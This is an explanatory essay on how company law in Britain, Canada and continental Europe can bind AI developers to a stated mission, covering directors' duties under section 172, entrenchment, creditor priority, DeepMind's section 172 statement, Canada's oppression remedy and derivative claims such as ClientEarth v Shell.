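# How company law outside the United States binds AI developers to a mission

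## What can hold a company to its mission, and six questions to ask

Company law determines who owns a company, who runs it, and who can sue its owners or managers. It matters to AI governance because many AI developers say they have a purpose beyond profit, such as safety or open research, and the strength of that promise depends largely on the legal entity behind it. A mission constraint is a legal rule that stops a company's owners or managers from abandoning a stated purpose, or makes it harder for them to do so. In the United States, Anthropic and OpenAI both use the public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Developers in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, China and the Gulf work under different statutes, with different company forms and rules on who can sue.

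Nine of these developers come up repeatedly. Google DeepMind is a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Mistral, in Paris, and Cohere, in Toronto, build language models and sell them largely to businesses and governments. Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, became known for serving German industry and public authorities. The other five are Chinese. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Moonshot, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, a spin-off from Tsinghua University in the same city, makes the GLM models. MiniMax and StepFun, both in Shanghai, build models that work with text, images and sound.

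### The company and the people in it

Registration turns a company into a legal person. The official notes to Britain's *Companies Act 2006* describe the company as distinct from its members, who own it, and its directors, who manage it. The company can hold the model weights, sign the contracts for computing power and owe the debts. A founder who promises in an interview never to build weapons therefore makes a personal promise that does not commit the company.

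A company's members are usually its shareholders. Section 112 of the *Companies Act 2006* defines members as the people who signed the founding memorandum, plus anyone who later agrees to join and whose name the company enters in its register. The Act requires a private company to have at least one director and a public company at least two.

British companies normally have a one-tier board, on which executives and outside directors sit together. A German stock corporation has two tiers: a management board runs the business, and a separate supervisory board appoints, removes and oversees the managers. To judge whether German managers can drift from a mission, one therefore has to ask who chooses the supervisory board's members. In larger companies, employees elect some of them.

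The articles are the company's constitution. Under Part 3 of the British statute, *A company's constitution*, they bind the company and its members like a contract, as if each had formally promised to observe them. People outside the company are not party to that promise.

Members act by passing resolutions. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, an ordinary resolution needs a simple majority and a special resolution needs at least 75%. On a show of hands, each member present has one vote, while on a poll each share carries one vote unless the articles provide otherwise. A poll counts only the votes cast. A written resolution, which private companies can use instead of a meeting, needs the required majority of all eligible members' voting rights, so not voting has the same effect as voting against.

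Changing the articles takes a special resolution. Members can make chosen provisions harder to change, which lawyers call entrenchment, but *A company's constitution* allows this only when the company is formed or when every member agrees. Members cannot make a provision permanent, because all of them acting together can always amend it, and so can a court with the power to alter articles. An entrenched purpose is therefore secure only while at least one member refuses to change it. A founder who fears a later change of heart can issue a single share to an outside guardian, such as a charity, and entrench the purpose so that no amendment passes without the guardian's consent.

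### Shares, guarantees, associations and foundations

Most AI developers are companies with shares because shares are what investors buy. Part 1 of the British statute, *General introductory provisions*, distinguishes two kinds of limited company by their members' liability. Members of a company limited by shares are liable for any amount unpaid on their shares, while members of a company limited by guarantee agree to contribute a set amount if the company is wound up.

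Company Law Club's *Companies Limited by Guarantee* explains that the members of a guarantee company control it but have no shares to sell. A would-be acquirer therefore has no shares to buy. The company can borrow, but it cannot raise money by issuing shares, which is a serious handicap for a laboratory that needs large amounts of computing power. Despite the form's charitable reputation, the Act does not prohibit a guarantee company from distributing profits, as Company Law Club notes, so any ban has to come from the company's articles or from some further status, such as that of a charity.

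Dutch law itself bans associations from distributing profits to their members, according to the 2014 text of Legislationline's *Dutch Civil Code (excerpts)* (1972). It defines an association as a legal person with members and a particular purpose. The general meeting appoints the board, though the articles may let outsiders choose up to half of it. Amending the articles takes two thirds of the votes cast, compared with 75% in Britain, unless the articles set another figure. By default, each member has one vote and the board decides whom to admit, so a board that wanted a new purpose could try to admit enough supporters to win the vote.

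A foundation has no members. Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024) quotes the Dutch definition of a foundation as a legal person, created by a legal act, whose purpose is to achieve an objective stated in its articles using capital allocated to it. The law firm Houthoff, in its *Whitepaper Stichting* (*stichting* is the Dutch word for foundation), concludes that no one owns a foundation. It also counts more than 200,000 Dutch foundations, most of which now serve economic, social or purely business ends. The word "foundation" in a developer's ownership chart therefore does not show that the entity is charitable, and a foundation can hold shares in an ordinary company.

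An organization without members lacks the people most likely to vote its purpose away, but also the people best placed to complain when the board ignores it, so someone else has to supervise the board. In Germany, a state authority does this for foundations. Winkler explains in a written statement to the Bundestag, the German parliament, that the founder fixes the purpose, the foundation's organs must carry it out, and the supervisory authority checks that they do and can compel them to.

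### Four things that are easy to confuse

In British law, a company's constitution consists of its articles and certain resolutions and agreements of its members, so a mission published only on its website is not part of it. The board can quickly rewrite the web page. Consumer or securities law may penalise a company for misleading people about its mission, but the company can comply by announcing that the mission has changed.

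A purpose clause is part of a company's articles. British companies once had to state their objects, the activities they existed to pursue, but the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* record that this requirement has ended. Under section 31 of the Act, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles "specifically restrict" them. Charities and community interest companies (businesses with a statutory duty to benefit a community) must still specify theirs, according to Company Law Club's *What are a company's objects?*. For other companies, a clause stating that the company aims to make AI safe may restrict nothing, whereas a clause confining it to safety research does. Even the stricter clause only forbids other business, and doesn't fix how much money or effort the company puts into safety research.

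The clause has some force over directors because section 171 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires each of them to act in accordance with the company's constitution. The duty in section 172 to promote the company's success also changes where a company has purposes other than its members' benefit. Directors owe these duties to the company, not to users, the public or the founder's ideals. The official notes to the Act describe directors' general duties as a code of conduct that "does not tell them in terms what to do", which leaves a board wide discretion to decide what a mission needs at a given time.

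The fourth thing, a right for someone outside the company to enforce its purpose, is by far the rarest. ICAEW's *Seven general directors' duties owed to a company*, guidance from the English chartered accountants' institute, states that in Britain, with limited exceptions, only the company can enforce its directors' duties. The main exception is the derivative claim, a lawsuit that a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, but a shareholder is hardly an outsider. A safety campaigner who finds a plain breach of the company's articles will usually have no claim.

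### Six questions

The same six questions apply to a London start-up, a German foundation and a Chinese state company. The answers must come from the articles and the statute. In Britain, much of the work is reading documents, because the articles are on a public register and a company must notify the registrar when it entrenches a provision.

1. What purpose do the articles or the statute state? If a British company's articles restrict nothing, it may pursue any lawful business.
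2. What may the directors weigh, and what must they weigh? Permission protects a director who puts the mission ahead of profit. Only an obligation troubles a director who does the reverse.
3. Who appoints and removes the directors? The answer may be a founder, a parent company, a foundation, the employees or a state.
4. Who can change the purpose, and by what majority? The percentage means little until one has counted who holds the votes. Private contracts between shareholders can also add vetoes that the register does not show.
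5. Who can enforce the purpose, and with what remedy? A court order to stop is worth more to a mission than damages paid years later to the company that strayed.
6. What happens on a sale, a listing or a winding up? Some forms carry an asset lock, a rule that keeps assets from passing to the owners beyond a set limit.

### An invented company: 60% and 40%

Larkfield AI Ltd is a hypothetical British private company with 100 ordinary shares. The founder holds 60 and an investor holds 40. The articles restrict the company to developing AI "safely and for the public benefit". They contain no entrenched provisions and give every share one vote.

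Suppose the founder, who has 60% of the votes, proposes to delete the clause. Deletion requires 75%, so the investor can block it, but at a meeting the investor has to vote against it to do so. If the investor attends and abstains on a poll, the founder has all 60 of the votes cast and the resolution passes. A written resolution would fail if the investor abstained, because it needs 75% of all 100 votes.

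The block also depends on the investor keeping more than a quarter of the votes. If the founder buys 15 of the investor's shares, the founder alone has the 75% needed to change the purpose. If Larkfield issues 60 new shares to a backer who sides with the founder, the investor's 40 shares become exactly 25% of 160, and the founder and backer together have the other 75%. The investor may never have cared about the mission, and can use its veto over changing the purpose to bargain. If the founder and investor agree on a price, they can delete the clause together, and the change takes effect when the registrar records it.

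Controlling the board is simpler. Under section 168 of the *Companies Act 2006*, members can remove a director before their term ends by ordinary resolution at a meeting, despite any agreement between the company and the director. The founder's 60 votes on a poll are enough. The director is entitled to speak at the meeting and to have written representations sent to the members, which may embarrass the founder but cannot stop the removal.

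The articles could have changed this result. If they give a director's shares extra votes, for example three each, the director may be able to defeat the resolution, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. If Larkfield's articles did this for a director who held the 40 shares, that director would have 120 votes against the founder's 60. The House of Lords accepted such a clause in *Bushell v Faith* (1970), over the dissent of Lord Morris, who thought it made a mockery of the law. *Removal of Directors*, a chapter on the case, argues that he was right. For now the device remains available to those who bargain for it early, which Larkfield's investor did not do.

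The founder therefore keeps control of the board and can let the mission lapse without amending the articles. The directors cut the safety team from thirty people to two and shorten testing from three months to a week. They still describe every product as safe and beneficial, and they can say they honestly believe the public benefit requires faster release. Larkfield's loose wording makes that hard to disprove. If the directors have breached a duty, the claim belongs to the company, and the board that the founder chose initially decides whether to sue. The investor can attempt a derivative claim, but the two remaining members of the safety team and the customers cannot.

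A sale of all 100 shares ends even the protection against amendment, because the buyer holds every vote and can delete the clause on the first day. If a buyer takes only the founder's 60 shares, the investor can still block an amendment. If Larkfield is wound up, whatever remains after the creditors are paid goes to the two shareholders in proportion to their shares, because the articles contain no asset lock.

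Larkfield could fix some of these problems while its founder and investor are still on good terms. An entrenched clause and a single share held by a guardian would protect the mission even if both of them changed their minds. They would also protect it if the company were sold, as long as the guardian refused to sell its share. Neglect of the mission is harder to prevent. The clause would have to be precise enough to make a breach visible, such as a ban on releasing any model before a named outside body has tested it, and the guardian would need the money and the will to go to court over a breach.

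## Reading what directors owe: the United Kingdom and Canada

Larkfield's directors could cut their safety team without an obvious breach because British law leaves most business decisions to the board. But the law does specify whom the board must benefit, and Britain and Canada differ on this. A director who wants to put safety ahead of revenue needs to know how far each country's law allows it, and anyone relying on that director also needs to know whether the law ever requires it.

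### Section 172(1), phrase by phrase

Under section 172(1) of the *Companies Act 2006*, every director must honestly aim at "the success of the company for the benefit of its members as a whole". Along the way the director must have regard to six factors, among other matters:

- (a) the long-term consequences of a decision
- (b) the interests of the company's employees
- (c) its relationships with suppliers, customers and others
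- (d) its effect on the community and the environment
- (e) its reputation for high standards of conduct
- (f) fairness between its members

The test of good faith depends on what the director actually believed. Kabour (2021), in *What effect does the enlightened shareholder value principle in the Companies Act*, traces it to *Re Smith & Fawcett* (1942), which left the company's best interests to the directors' judgment rather than the court's. A judge cannot condemn a product launch just because they think it was bad business. A claimant has to show, perhaps from emails or minutes, that the director did not believe the launch would help the company.

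Honest belief is no longer a complete defence after the UK Supreme Court's *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others v Costa* (2026). Spring Media Investments, which owned a group of creative agencies, had agreed with its investors to work towards a sale by the end of 2019. Its chairman, Francesco Costa, had sole charge of the sale and thought a later sale would bring a higher price. He let the other directors believe that the company was keeping to the agreement while he delayed, and the pandemic then ended the prospect of a profitable sale. Costa argued that the duty of good faith covered only his thinking. The court unanimously held that it also covers conduct, so a director who secretly works against the board's chosen strategy breaches section 172, however sincere he is. Costa had to buy Saxon Woods's shares, about 22% of the company, at their value at the end of 2019.

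The *Companies Act 2006* does not define "success". According to its official notes, directors decide in good faith what success means and how to achieve it. Section 172 does not use the word "maximise", though critics often describe the duty as one to maximise shareholders' returns. A board may prefer slow growth to quick profit, but section 172(1) does not let it pursue a public good that it expects to leave the members worse off overall.

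The six factors do not change that aim. According to Kabour, the official review of company law that began in 1998 considered making companies serve several groups for their own sake and rejected the idea. The result was enlightened shareholder value, the rule that directors serve the members' benefit while having regard to other interests. In *Directors' duties and corporate purpose re-examined*, the law firm Travers Smith calls the factors instrumental, meaning that they count to the extent that they affect shareholder value. Twentyman and Murray (2022), in *A Bridge to Better Business*, describe the obligation as procedural, because a board can consider the community's interests and then set them aside.

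The official notes are a little stricter. They say that lip service to the factors is not enough and that directors must consider them with reasonable care. But they also say that a director who acted in good faith is not liable for a procedural failure if following the procedure would have led to the same decision. On that reading, directors who never discussed a model's danger to the public have a defence if they would have released it anyway.

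### Putting a mission in the members' place

Under section 172(2), to the extent that a company has purposes other than its members' benefit, its directors must promote those purposes instead. The official notes give charities and community interest companies as examples, and add that any company can have "unselfish" objectives that prevail over its members' interests. An AI developer therefore does not need a special legal form to use the subsection.

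It does need careful wording. Larkfield's clause restricts the company to developing AI "safely and for the public benefit", which limits its business but leaves room for argument about whose interests come first. A clause written with section 172(2) in mind might read:

> The purposes of the company are (1) to develop AI systems without exposing the public to serious harm, and (2) to benefit its members. If these purposes conflict, purpose (1) prevails. The company shall not release a model until an independent body named by the guardian has tested it and reported to the board.

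The opening sentence uses the Act's own word, "purposes", so that nobody can treat it as only a list of permitted activities. According to the official notes, directors of a company with mixed purposes judge for themselves how far the other purposes displace the members' benefit, so without the ranking a board could give safety a token weight. The testing rule works differently from a purpose, because a director who releases an untested model breaches the constitution whatever he believed about the public good.

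Many companies already use a milder version. B Corps are companies that B Lab, a private non-profit, has certified for their social and environmental performance. Travers Smith counted more than 1,300 in Britain in July 2023. Twentyman and Murray explain that, to qualify, a company must amend its articles to commit itself to having a positive impact on society and considering all its stakeholders. Those words protect a board that gives up some profit for safety, but they do not rank safety above profit, so an AI developer that copied them would still leave the choice to its directors.

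A shareholders' agreement is a less certain place for the mission than the articles. In *Saxon Woods*, the Court of Appeal had held that the investors' agreement conclusively defined success for the company. The UK Supreme Court reached no final view on that point because it could decide the case without it. Until a court settles the question, a founder should put the purpose in the articles, even if the investors have signed a private agreement.

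### When creditors come first

Protecting creditors takes priority over a mission clause as the company approaches insolvency. Section 172(3) makes the directors' duty, including a purpose adopted under section 172(2), subject to the rules that protect creditors. The official notes left the courts to decide how those rules apply before a company fails, and the leading decision is the UK Supreme Court's *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA and others* (2022).

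In May 2009 the directors of AWA paid a dividend of €135 million to its only shareholder, Sequana. AWA was solvent, but it faced pollution liabilities of uncertain size, and it entered insolvent administration almost ten years later. The court held that the directors had not breached their duty, because a real risk of future insolvency was not enough to require them to consider creditors' interests. The majority held that directors must consider those interests when they know, or ought to know, that the company is insolvent or on the border of insolvency, or that insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. They must then give creditors' interests more weight as the company's finances worsen. Once insolvent liquidation or administration is inevitable, those interests become paramount.

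An AI laboratory can lose money for years without reaching that point if investors keep funding it. But if a funding round collapses and the laboratory can no longer pay for its computing power, its directors may have to license a model they would have withheld for the sake of the mission. The court held that shareholders have no power to ratify a breach of duty that sacrifices the creditors' interests. Creditors cannot sue directly for the breach, because directors still owe the duty to the company.

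### DeepMind's statement for 2024

Large British companies must publish a yearly statement of how their directors have had regard to the six factors. The statement for 2024 from DeepMind Technologies Limited, the company behind Google DeepMind, is about a page long. The table goes through this statement, *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, factor by factor.

| Factor | What the directors report | What a reader still cannot learn |
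|---|---|---|
| (a) Long term | Policies and processes manage the company's risks, with more detail in the strategic report | Whether a long-term risk changed any decision |
| (b) Employees | Other Alphabet companies employ the workforce | How the directors weighed the interests of the people who build the models |
| (c) Business relationships | Management informs Alphabet's board, and the company's directors receive the same information | Which relationships matter most, and what the directors did with the information |
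| (d) Community and environment | The company takes part in the group's community and environmental initiatives | What effect its AI systems have on the public |
| (e) Reputation | The company takes part in the group's initiatives on ethical conduct | What standard the directors apply, and who checks it |
| (f) Fairness between members | Only a general assurance that the directors considered all six factors | Little, since the company belongs to Alphabet |

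The directors name no risks specific to AI, such as misuse of a model or loss of control over one, and they describe no release that they delayed or changed. They do state a mission, to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity and improve billions of people's lives". Including the mission in a yearly statement does not make it a purpose under section 172(2), so a reader has to check the company's articles to learn whether it alters the directors' duty.

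The group's structure leaves several factors with little meaning for DeepMind. DeepMind provides research and development services to other Alphabet companies, so its success for the benefit of its members largely means its usefulness to Alphabet. Factor (b) concerns the company's own employees, but other companies in the group employ the workforce. It is also unclear whether DeepMind's directors could hold back a model that Alphabet wanted, because that depends on the parent's power over its subsidiary.

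Other companies also write as generally as DeepMind does. Twentyman and Murray report that Britain's accounting regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, found in 2021 that section 172 statements can tend towards boilerplate with little connection to the company's strategy or decisions. For someone judging an AI developer, such a statement mainly shows who employs the staff and where information goes, and is weak evidence of how the board would behave when safety becomes expensive.

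### Canada: a duty to the corporation

British and Canadian directors owe their main duty to the company itself. Unlike Canadian law, British law defines the company's success by the benefit to its members, unless the company has another purpose. Section 122(1)(a) of the federal Canada Business Corporations Act requires directors to act honestly and in good faith with a view to the best interests of the corporation.

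The Supreme Court of Canada explained those words in *Peoples Department Stores v Wise* (2004). The three Wise brothers ran two retail chains, Wise and Peoples, and adopted a joint purchasing scheme that left Wise owing Peoples large sums. Both chains went bankrupt, and the trustee for Peoples sued the brothers. The court found that they had honestly tried to solve a real inventory problem and had not breached their duty. It held that the corporation's best interests are not the same as those of its shareholders, and that directors may also consider employees, suppliers, creditors, consumers, governments and the environment. Unlike the British creditor duty, the Canadian duty does not shift towards creditors as insolvency approaches.

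*BCE Inc v 1976 Debentureholders* (2008) tested the same idea in a takeover. Investors wanted to buy BCE, the parent of the telephone company Bell Canada, largely with borrowed money that Bell Canada would guarantee. BCE's shareholders would receive a high price, while Bell Canada's existing bonds would lose about a fifth of their value. The bondholders objected, but the Supreme Court ruled against them. It held that no group's interests automatically prevail and that directors must resolve conflicts by judging what is best for the corporation. The court also described a duty to treat affected stakeholders fairly, as befits a responsible corporate citizen. That comes close to an obligation towards outsiders, but the court tied it to the corporation's interests and deferred to reasonable business decisions.

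In 2019 the Canadian Parliament put much of this into section 122(1.1) of the federal statute. Directors may consider the interests of shareholders, employees, retirees and pensioners, creditors, consumers and governments, as well as the environment and the corporation's long-term interests. The list is open-ended, and directors need not consider any particular item on it. British directors must consider the community but, by default, may help it only as a way of benefiting the members. Canadian directors have more freedom to treat the interests of people outside the company as part of what is good for the corporation.

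### The oppression remedy

Under section 241 of Canada's federal corporate statute, a court can intervene if a company's conduct oppresses, unfairly prejudices or unfairly disregards the interests of a security holder, creditor, director or officer. The court can halt a transaction, replace directors, amend the articles or order compensation.

Current and former security holders, directors and officers of the company may apply for an oppression remedy, as may the federal official who administers the statute. A court may also admit anyone else it considers a "proper person", which sometimes includes creditors. Under *BCE*, a decision of the Supreme Court of Canada, judges ask whether the applicant reasonably expected the company to act in a certain way and, if so, whether the company defeated that expectation through oppression, unfair prejudice or unfair disregard. They consider factors such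 as the company's past practice, its promises and what applicants could have done to protect themselves.

This could help a mission in one situation. An investor who bought shares after the company promised outside testing of every model could argue that it reasonably expected the testing to continue. An AI safety group would have a much harder time because, even if a judge accepted it as a proper person, it would have to show harm to the interests of a security holder, creditor, director or officer. Harm to the public alone would not be enough. An investor angry about a delayed launch can also use the remedy, so a board that expects delays should avoid promising investors a release date.

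### Benefit companies, Cohere and LawZero

British Columbia has offered a type of company with a built-in mission, called a benefit company, since 2020. A benefit company must commit in its articles to conduct business responsibly and sustainably and to promote one or more public benefits. Its directors must pursue those commitments and balance them against the company's best interests. The company publishes a yearly report that measures its performance against an outside body's standard.

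Enforcement is much weaker than the commitment. Directors owe the new duty to the company, not to the people it is meant to benefit. Only shareholders with a minimum stake, generally 2% of the shares, can sue over it, and the court cannot award damages. Shareholders can also give up the status by special resolution. The form requires an AI developer's directors to do the balancing that section 122(1.1) makes optional, but only the developer's own investors can enforce it.

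Cohere Inc. is a business corporation that has sold shares to venture funds and technology companies. That form alone does not give its directors a safety mission. If Cohere falls under the federal statute, section 122(1.1) allows them to consider the public. Ontario's business statute has no such provision, although *BCE* would still guide an Ontario court and the province has its own oppression remedy. The corporate registers show which statute governs the company, and any special purpose would be in its articles.

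LawZero is a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 to develop safer AI. It has no shareholders. Non-profits in Canada can incorporate under federal or provincial law, and the register again shows which rules apply. A federal non-profit must state its purpose in its articles and cannot distribute its profits to its members. The members can change that purpose by a two-thirds vote, a requirement that offers little protection if the directors are the only members. Anyone relying on LawZero's mission would need to know who its members are and who admits new ones.

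### One decision under both laws

Suppose Larkfield's next model would earn £40 million in its first six months. A week before the launch, the safety team finds that the model gives users effective help in attacking hospital networks. Fixing it will take six months, and a rival plans to launch a similar model in the meantime.

If Larkfield's directors wait, section 172(1) protects them as long as they honestly think that waiting serves the members. They can argue that Larkfield would lose its customers and its reputation if an attack were traced to the model. A court cannot overrule them just because it would have taken the £40 million. Their legal position is weaker if they delay purely for the hospitals' sake and expect the delay to cost the members more than it could ever save them. To do that, they need a purpose under section 172(2).

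If Larkfield's directors launch, the same discretion protects them. The duty of reasonable care means they cannot simply ignore the safety team's report. WilmerHale's *AI and Directors' Duties* argues that AI creates no new duties, but that directors must understand their company's important AI systems and the risks these create. Larkfield's directors can read the report, consider the hospitals, and still honestly conclude that launching first is best for the members. English courts are reluctant to reweigh such choices. Travers Smith describes how the High Court dismissed a claim by the charity ClientEarth over the Shell directors' handling of climate risk at an early stage, and left the weighing to the board. Section 172 does not prohibit the launch, though criminal law or a regulator might stop it.

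Suppose the board votes four to one to launch, and the dissenter is the chief scientist, who believes that people will die as a result. She can argue, vote against the launch, ask the secretary to record her dissent in the minutes, and resign. If she secretly tells the engineers to slow down and reports to the board that the launch is on schedule, she acts much as Costa did and breaches her duty, even if she is right about the danger. The rule can also protect safety, because a director who secretly releases a model that the board has decided to hold back breaches the same duty.

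If Larkfield were a Toronto company under the federal statute, its board could more easily justify a delay. The directors could treat the safety of hospitals as part of the corporation's long-term interest without first working out its value to shareholders. They could also decide to launch because the corporation needs the £40 million to survive. An investor could seek the oppression remedy against a delay if the company had promised a launch date, while the hospitals would struggle to use it against a release. UK and Canadian law both permit the delay but require it only if the articles contain something as definite as the testing rule.

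### The case for changing section 172, and the reply

The Better Business Act campaign, which more than 3,000 businesses support, wants British law to give equal weight to people, planet and profit, so that directors answer for more than the members' benefit. Its *Corporate governance reform isn't optional, it's how business builds resilience* (2026) argues that the change would free directors to balance competing interests and that companies run this way do better. It cites figures showing that small and medium-sized B Corps increased their turnover at almost seven times the rate of comparable British firms. That comparison cannot show that the legal wording caused the growth, because companies choose to become B Corps, and firms already doing well may be more likely to apply.

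A more persuasive argument concerns fear of litigation. Twentyman and Murray want a "safe harbour" for directors who reasonably favour employees or the public and then face disgruntled shareholders. They also cite a British Academy report that found British law already permits companies to adopt wider purposes, but few do. Section 172(2) helps only if a company's members agree to use it, so a new default would reach AI developers whose investors would never agree.

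A bill introduced by Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, would require directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of the environment and employees as well as members, according to Butler and Briggs (2026) in *Private Member's Bill seeks to broaden company directors' duties*. The bill defines the environment to include the social environment, which is wide enough to cover harm that an AI system does to the public. The High Pay Centre, a think tank, supported the bill in its briefing for MPs, *Company Directors (Duties) Bill* (2025), but asked for an explicit duty to wider society and more thought about enforcement.

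Travers Smith replies that companies can already choose a different purpose and that equal duties to everyone would give directors no way to settle a trade-off. For example, raising prices to pay staff more helps employees at customers' expense, so a board could face a complaint whether or not it did so. Butler and Briggs expect more claims against directors, who might have to make highly subjective judgments about what serves their employees or wider society. The courts would then have to decide how much discretion to allow directors.

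The reply is strong for AI developers whose owners want a mission, because a precise clause under section 172(2) binds a board more tightly than the bill would. But present law does not make other owners adopt a mission, so the reply is weak for their companies. Even so, the bill would mostly have widened the board's choices. Larkfield's directors could have defended the launch by pointing to the jobs that £40 million would pay for, and the hospitals would still have had no right to sue.

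### Where reform and reporting stand

The House of Commons debated the bill for four minutes on 4 July 2025. Hansard's *Company Directors (Duties) Bill* (2025) records that the business minister, Justin Madders, declined to support it and pointed out that directors must already have regard to employees, the community and the environment. The debate ended without a vote. UK Parliament's *Company Directors (Duties) Bill* page, last updated on 30 April 2026, still listed the version as introduced as the current text. The King's Speech of 13 May, which Slaughter and May's *Corporate update bulletin* (2026) covers, opened a new session of Parliament. A private member's bill lapses when its session ends, so supporters would have to start again. The government had also dropped its own planned bill on audit and corporate governance in January 2026.

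Section 172 itself therefore stands, but the yearly statement may be abolished. The UK government's *Modernising Corporate Reporting to support long-term economic growth* (2026), a consultation opened on 7 September 2026, proposes replacing the statement with a description of the resources and relationships that matter to a company's long-term success, and how these relationships affected its decisions. The new reports would focus on financially material information for investors and creditors, so an AI developer could leave out a danger to the public that it did not expect to affect its finances. The consultation closes on 30 November 2026, and the government aims to publish the outcome within six months of closing.

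DeepMind might not have to write even the new report. One option would limit the requirement to publicly traded companies, which would exclude DeepMind, a private subsidiary. The government also plans to exempt certain wholly owned subsidiaries that a British parent covers in its own group report. Because Alphabet is American, DeepMind would qualify only if a British company between them in the ownership chain published such a report.

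## Finding out who can sue: shareholder claims in the United Kingdom and Europe

Weaker reporting matters more in Britain because people outside the boardroom cannot easily take directors to court. A claim for breach of section 172 belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to bring it, so directors who released a dangerous model would normally decide whether the company sues them.

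The English courts settled in *Foss v Harbottle* (1843) that normally only the company can sue for a wrong done to it. Without this rule, any of a listed company's thousands of shareholders could go to court over any decision they disliked. But the rule also lets wrongdoers block a claim against themselves, so judges made an exception called "fraud on the minority". The law firm Quinn Emanuel's guide *Derivative claims demystified* explains that the exception let a shareholder sue for the company when the alleged wrongdoers controlled it. Since 2007 shareholders in England, Wales and Northern Ireland have had a statutory version, the derivative claim in Part 11 of the Companies Act. The shareholder runs the case, and any damages go to the company.

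### Part 11, stage by stage

Section 260, in Part 11 of the *Companies Act 2006*, lets any member bring a derivative claim over a director's negligence, default, breach of duty or breach of trust. One share is enough, and a campaigner can buy it after the breach. The claim can also be brought against former directors and shadow directors (people whose instructions the board usually follows). DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so a claim under Part 11 would have to come from within the group.

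The member then needs the court's permission to continue. Section 261 requires the judge to dismiss the application unless the member's own evidence shows a prima facie case for permission. In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, Trower (2023) adopted an earlier judge's description of a prima facie case as one that would succeed if the defendant gave no answer. The judge first decides from the written documents, and a member who loses has seven days to ask for a hearing. The judge can direct the company to provide evidence only after the member passes this stage, so the member must already have good evidence of what happened in the boardroom.

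A second, fuller hearing follows. Section 263 of the *Companies Act 2006* obliges the court to refuse permission if a director following section 172 would not continue the claim, or if the company has authorised or ratified the conduct. Section 239 stops directors from using their own shares, or those of people connected with them, to ratify their breach. Otherwise the judge has a discretion, and must consider:

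- whether the member is acting in good faith
- how much importance a director following section 172 would attach to the claim
- whether the company is likely to authorise or ratify the conduct
- whether the company has decided not to sue
- whether the member could sue in their own right instead

The court must also have particular regard to the views of members with no personal interest in the matter. Claims can fail at this second stage too. In *Ryan v HSBC*, shareholders accused a bank of acting as their company's shadow director, and the High Court refused them permission to continue (Herbert Smith Freehills, *High Court refuses permission to continue derivative claim against bank*, 2023).

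The loser of an English lawsuit usually pays the winner's costs, but a company that takes part uninvited at the prima facie stage normally pays its own. If the claim passes that stage, the court can order the company to pay the claimant's costs, since the claim is for the company's benefit. Claimants cannot count on either protection, and ClientEarth received neither.

### ClientEarth v Shell

ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, held 27 shares in Shell when it sued the oil company's eleven directors in 2023. It alleged that the board had no credible way to carry out its strategy of reaching net zero emissions by 2050. Shell had set no interim target for cutting the total emissions from customers' use of its products, which make up most of an oil company's emissions, and it was still investing in new oil and gas projects. ClientEarth also accused the directors of failing to comply with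 a Dutch court's order to cut emissions by 45% by 2030.

ClientEarth relied on the duty to promote the company's success in section 172 and the duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence in section 174. It derived six narrower duties from these, including duties to give climate risk appropriate weight and to adopt strategies reasonably likely to meet Shell's targets. It asked the court to declare that the directors had breached their duties, and to order them to adopt a lawful climate strategy and comply with the Dutch judgment.

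Mr Justice Trower refused permission without a hearing in May 2023, and again after a hearing in July. He held that ClientEarth had not shown even a prima facie case. The six narrower duties conflicted with the principle that directors themselves decide how much weight to give each factor. An honest but unreasonable belief does not breach section 172, and a decision breaches section 174 only if it falls outside the range reasonably open to the board. The directors also had no separate duty under English law to make Shell obey a foreign court. ClientEarth did not accuse the directors of misleading their own board, the conduct that breached the duty of good faith in the later *Saxon Woods* case.

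ClientEarth's evidence was a further problem. It relied mainly on a long statement by one of its lawyers, who said he had no expertise in climate science, oil prices or accounting. Trower gave the lawyer's opinions very little weight. He also found that there was no universally accepted method for reaching Shell's targets, and that ClientEarth had not explained how the directors had gone wrong in weighing climate risk against everything else they had to consider.

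The remedy would have been a problem even in a stronger case. The judge thought the proposed order was too vague to enforce. He also saw no legitimate purpose in a declaration, because shareholders could express their view of the board by voting. In 2021, 88.4% of votes had already supported the strategy, and in 2022, 80% supported a progress report on it. The investors who backed ClientEarth's claim held about 0.17% of the shares.

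The judge also doubted ClientEarth's good faith, though he accepted that it honestly believed the claim would help Shell. He inferred from its 27 shares and the size and cost of the case that it would not have sued without its own policy agenda.

ClientEarth then had to pay Shell's costs. Trower (2023), in *ClientEarth v Shell Plc & Ors*, departed from the normal rule because the claim challenged a whole board's future strategy, was bound to attract publicity and would have been unusually expensive to hear in full. He added that the court would probably have invited Shell to take part anyway. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in November 2023, which ended the case.

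### Lord Carnwath's criticism

Lord Carnwath, a retired Supreme Court justice, thinks the judge was wrong on almost every point. In *ClientEarth v Shell* (Carnwath 2024), he argues that the directors had already balanced climate change against Shell's other interests when they chose the 2050 target, so the remaining question was whether they had any credible plan to meet it. The lack of a universally accepted method, he says, does not show that Shell had a credible one. He also sees no need for an expert at such an early stage, since lawyers routinely set out the facts when they challenge a public authority's decision.

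Carnwath agrees the proposed order was impractical, but thinks a declaration would have had a powerful effect because the board would have felt bound to respond. On good faith, he points out that every shareholder who sues has a purpose of their own. ClientEarth's claim was meant to help Shell carry out a strategy its directors had chosen. He also fears the costs ruling will leave future claimants unsure of what they risk.

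The judge had already rejected the distinction between choosing a strategy and carrying it out, because he saw both as business decisions and thought a board must be free to change its methods as conditions change. He also thought that anyone accusing eleven directors of acting in a way no reasonable director could should be able to prove it with expert evidence. The shareholder votes are another difficulty for ClientEarth, and Carnwath does not address them. Even if Carnwath is right about the prima facie stage, the court would have had to give those votes particular regard at the next stage.

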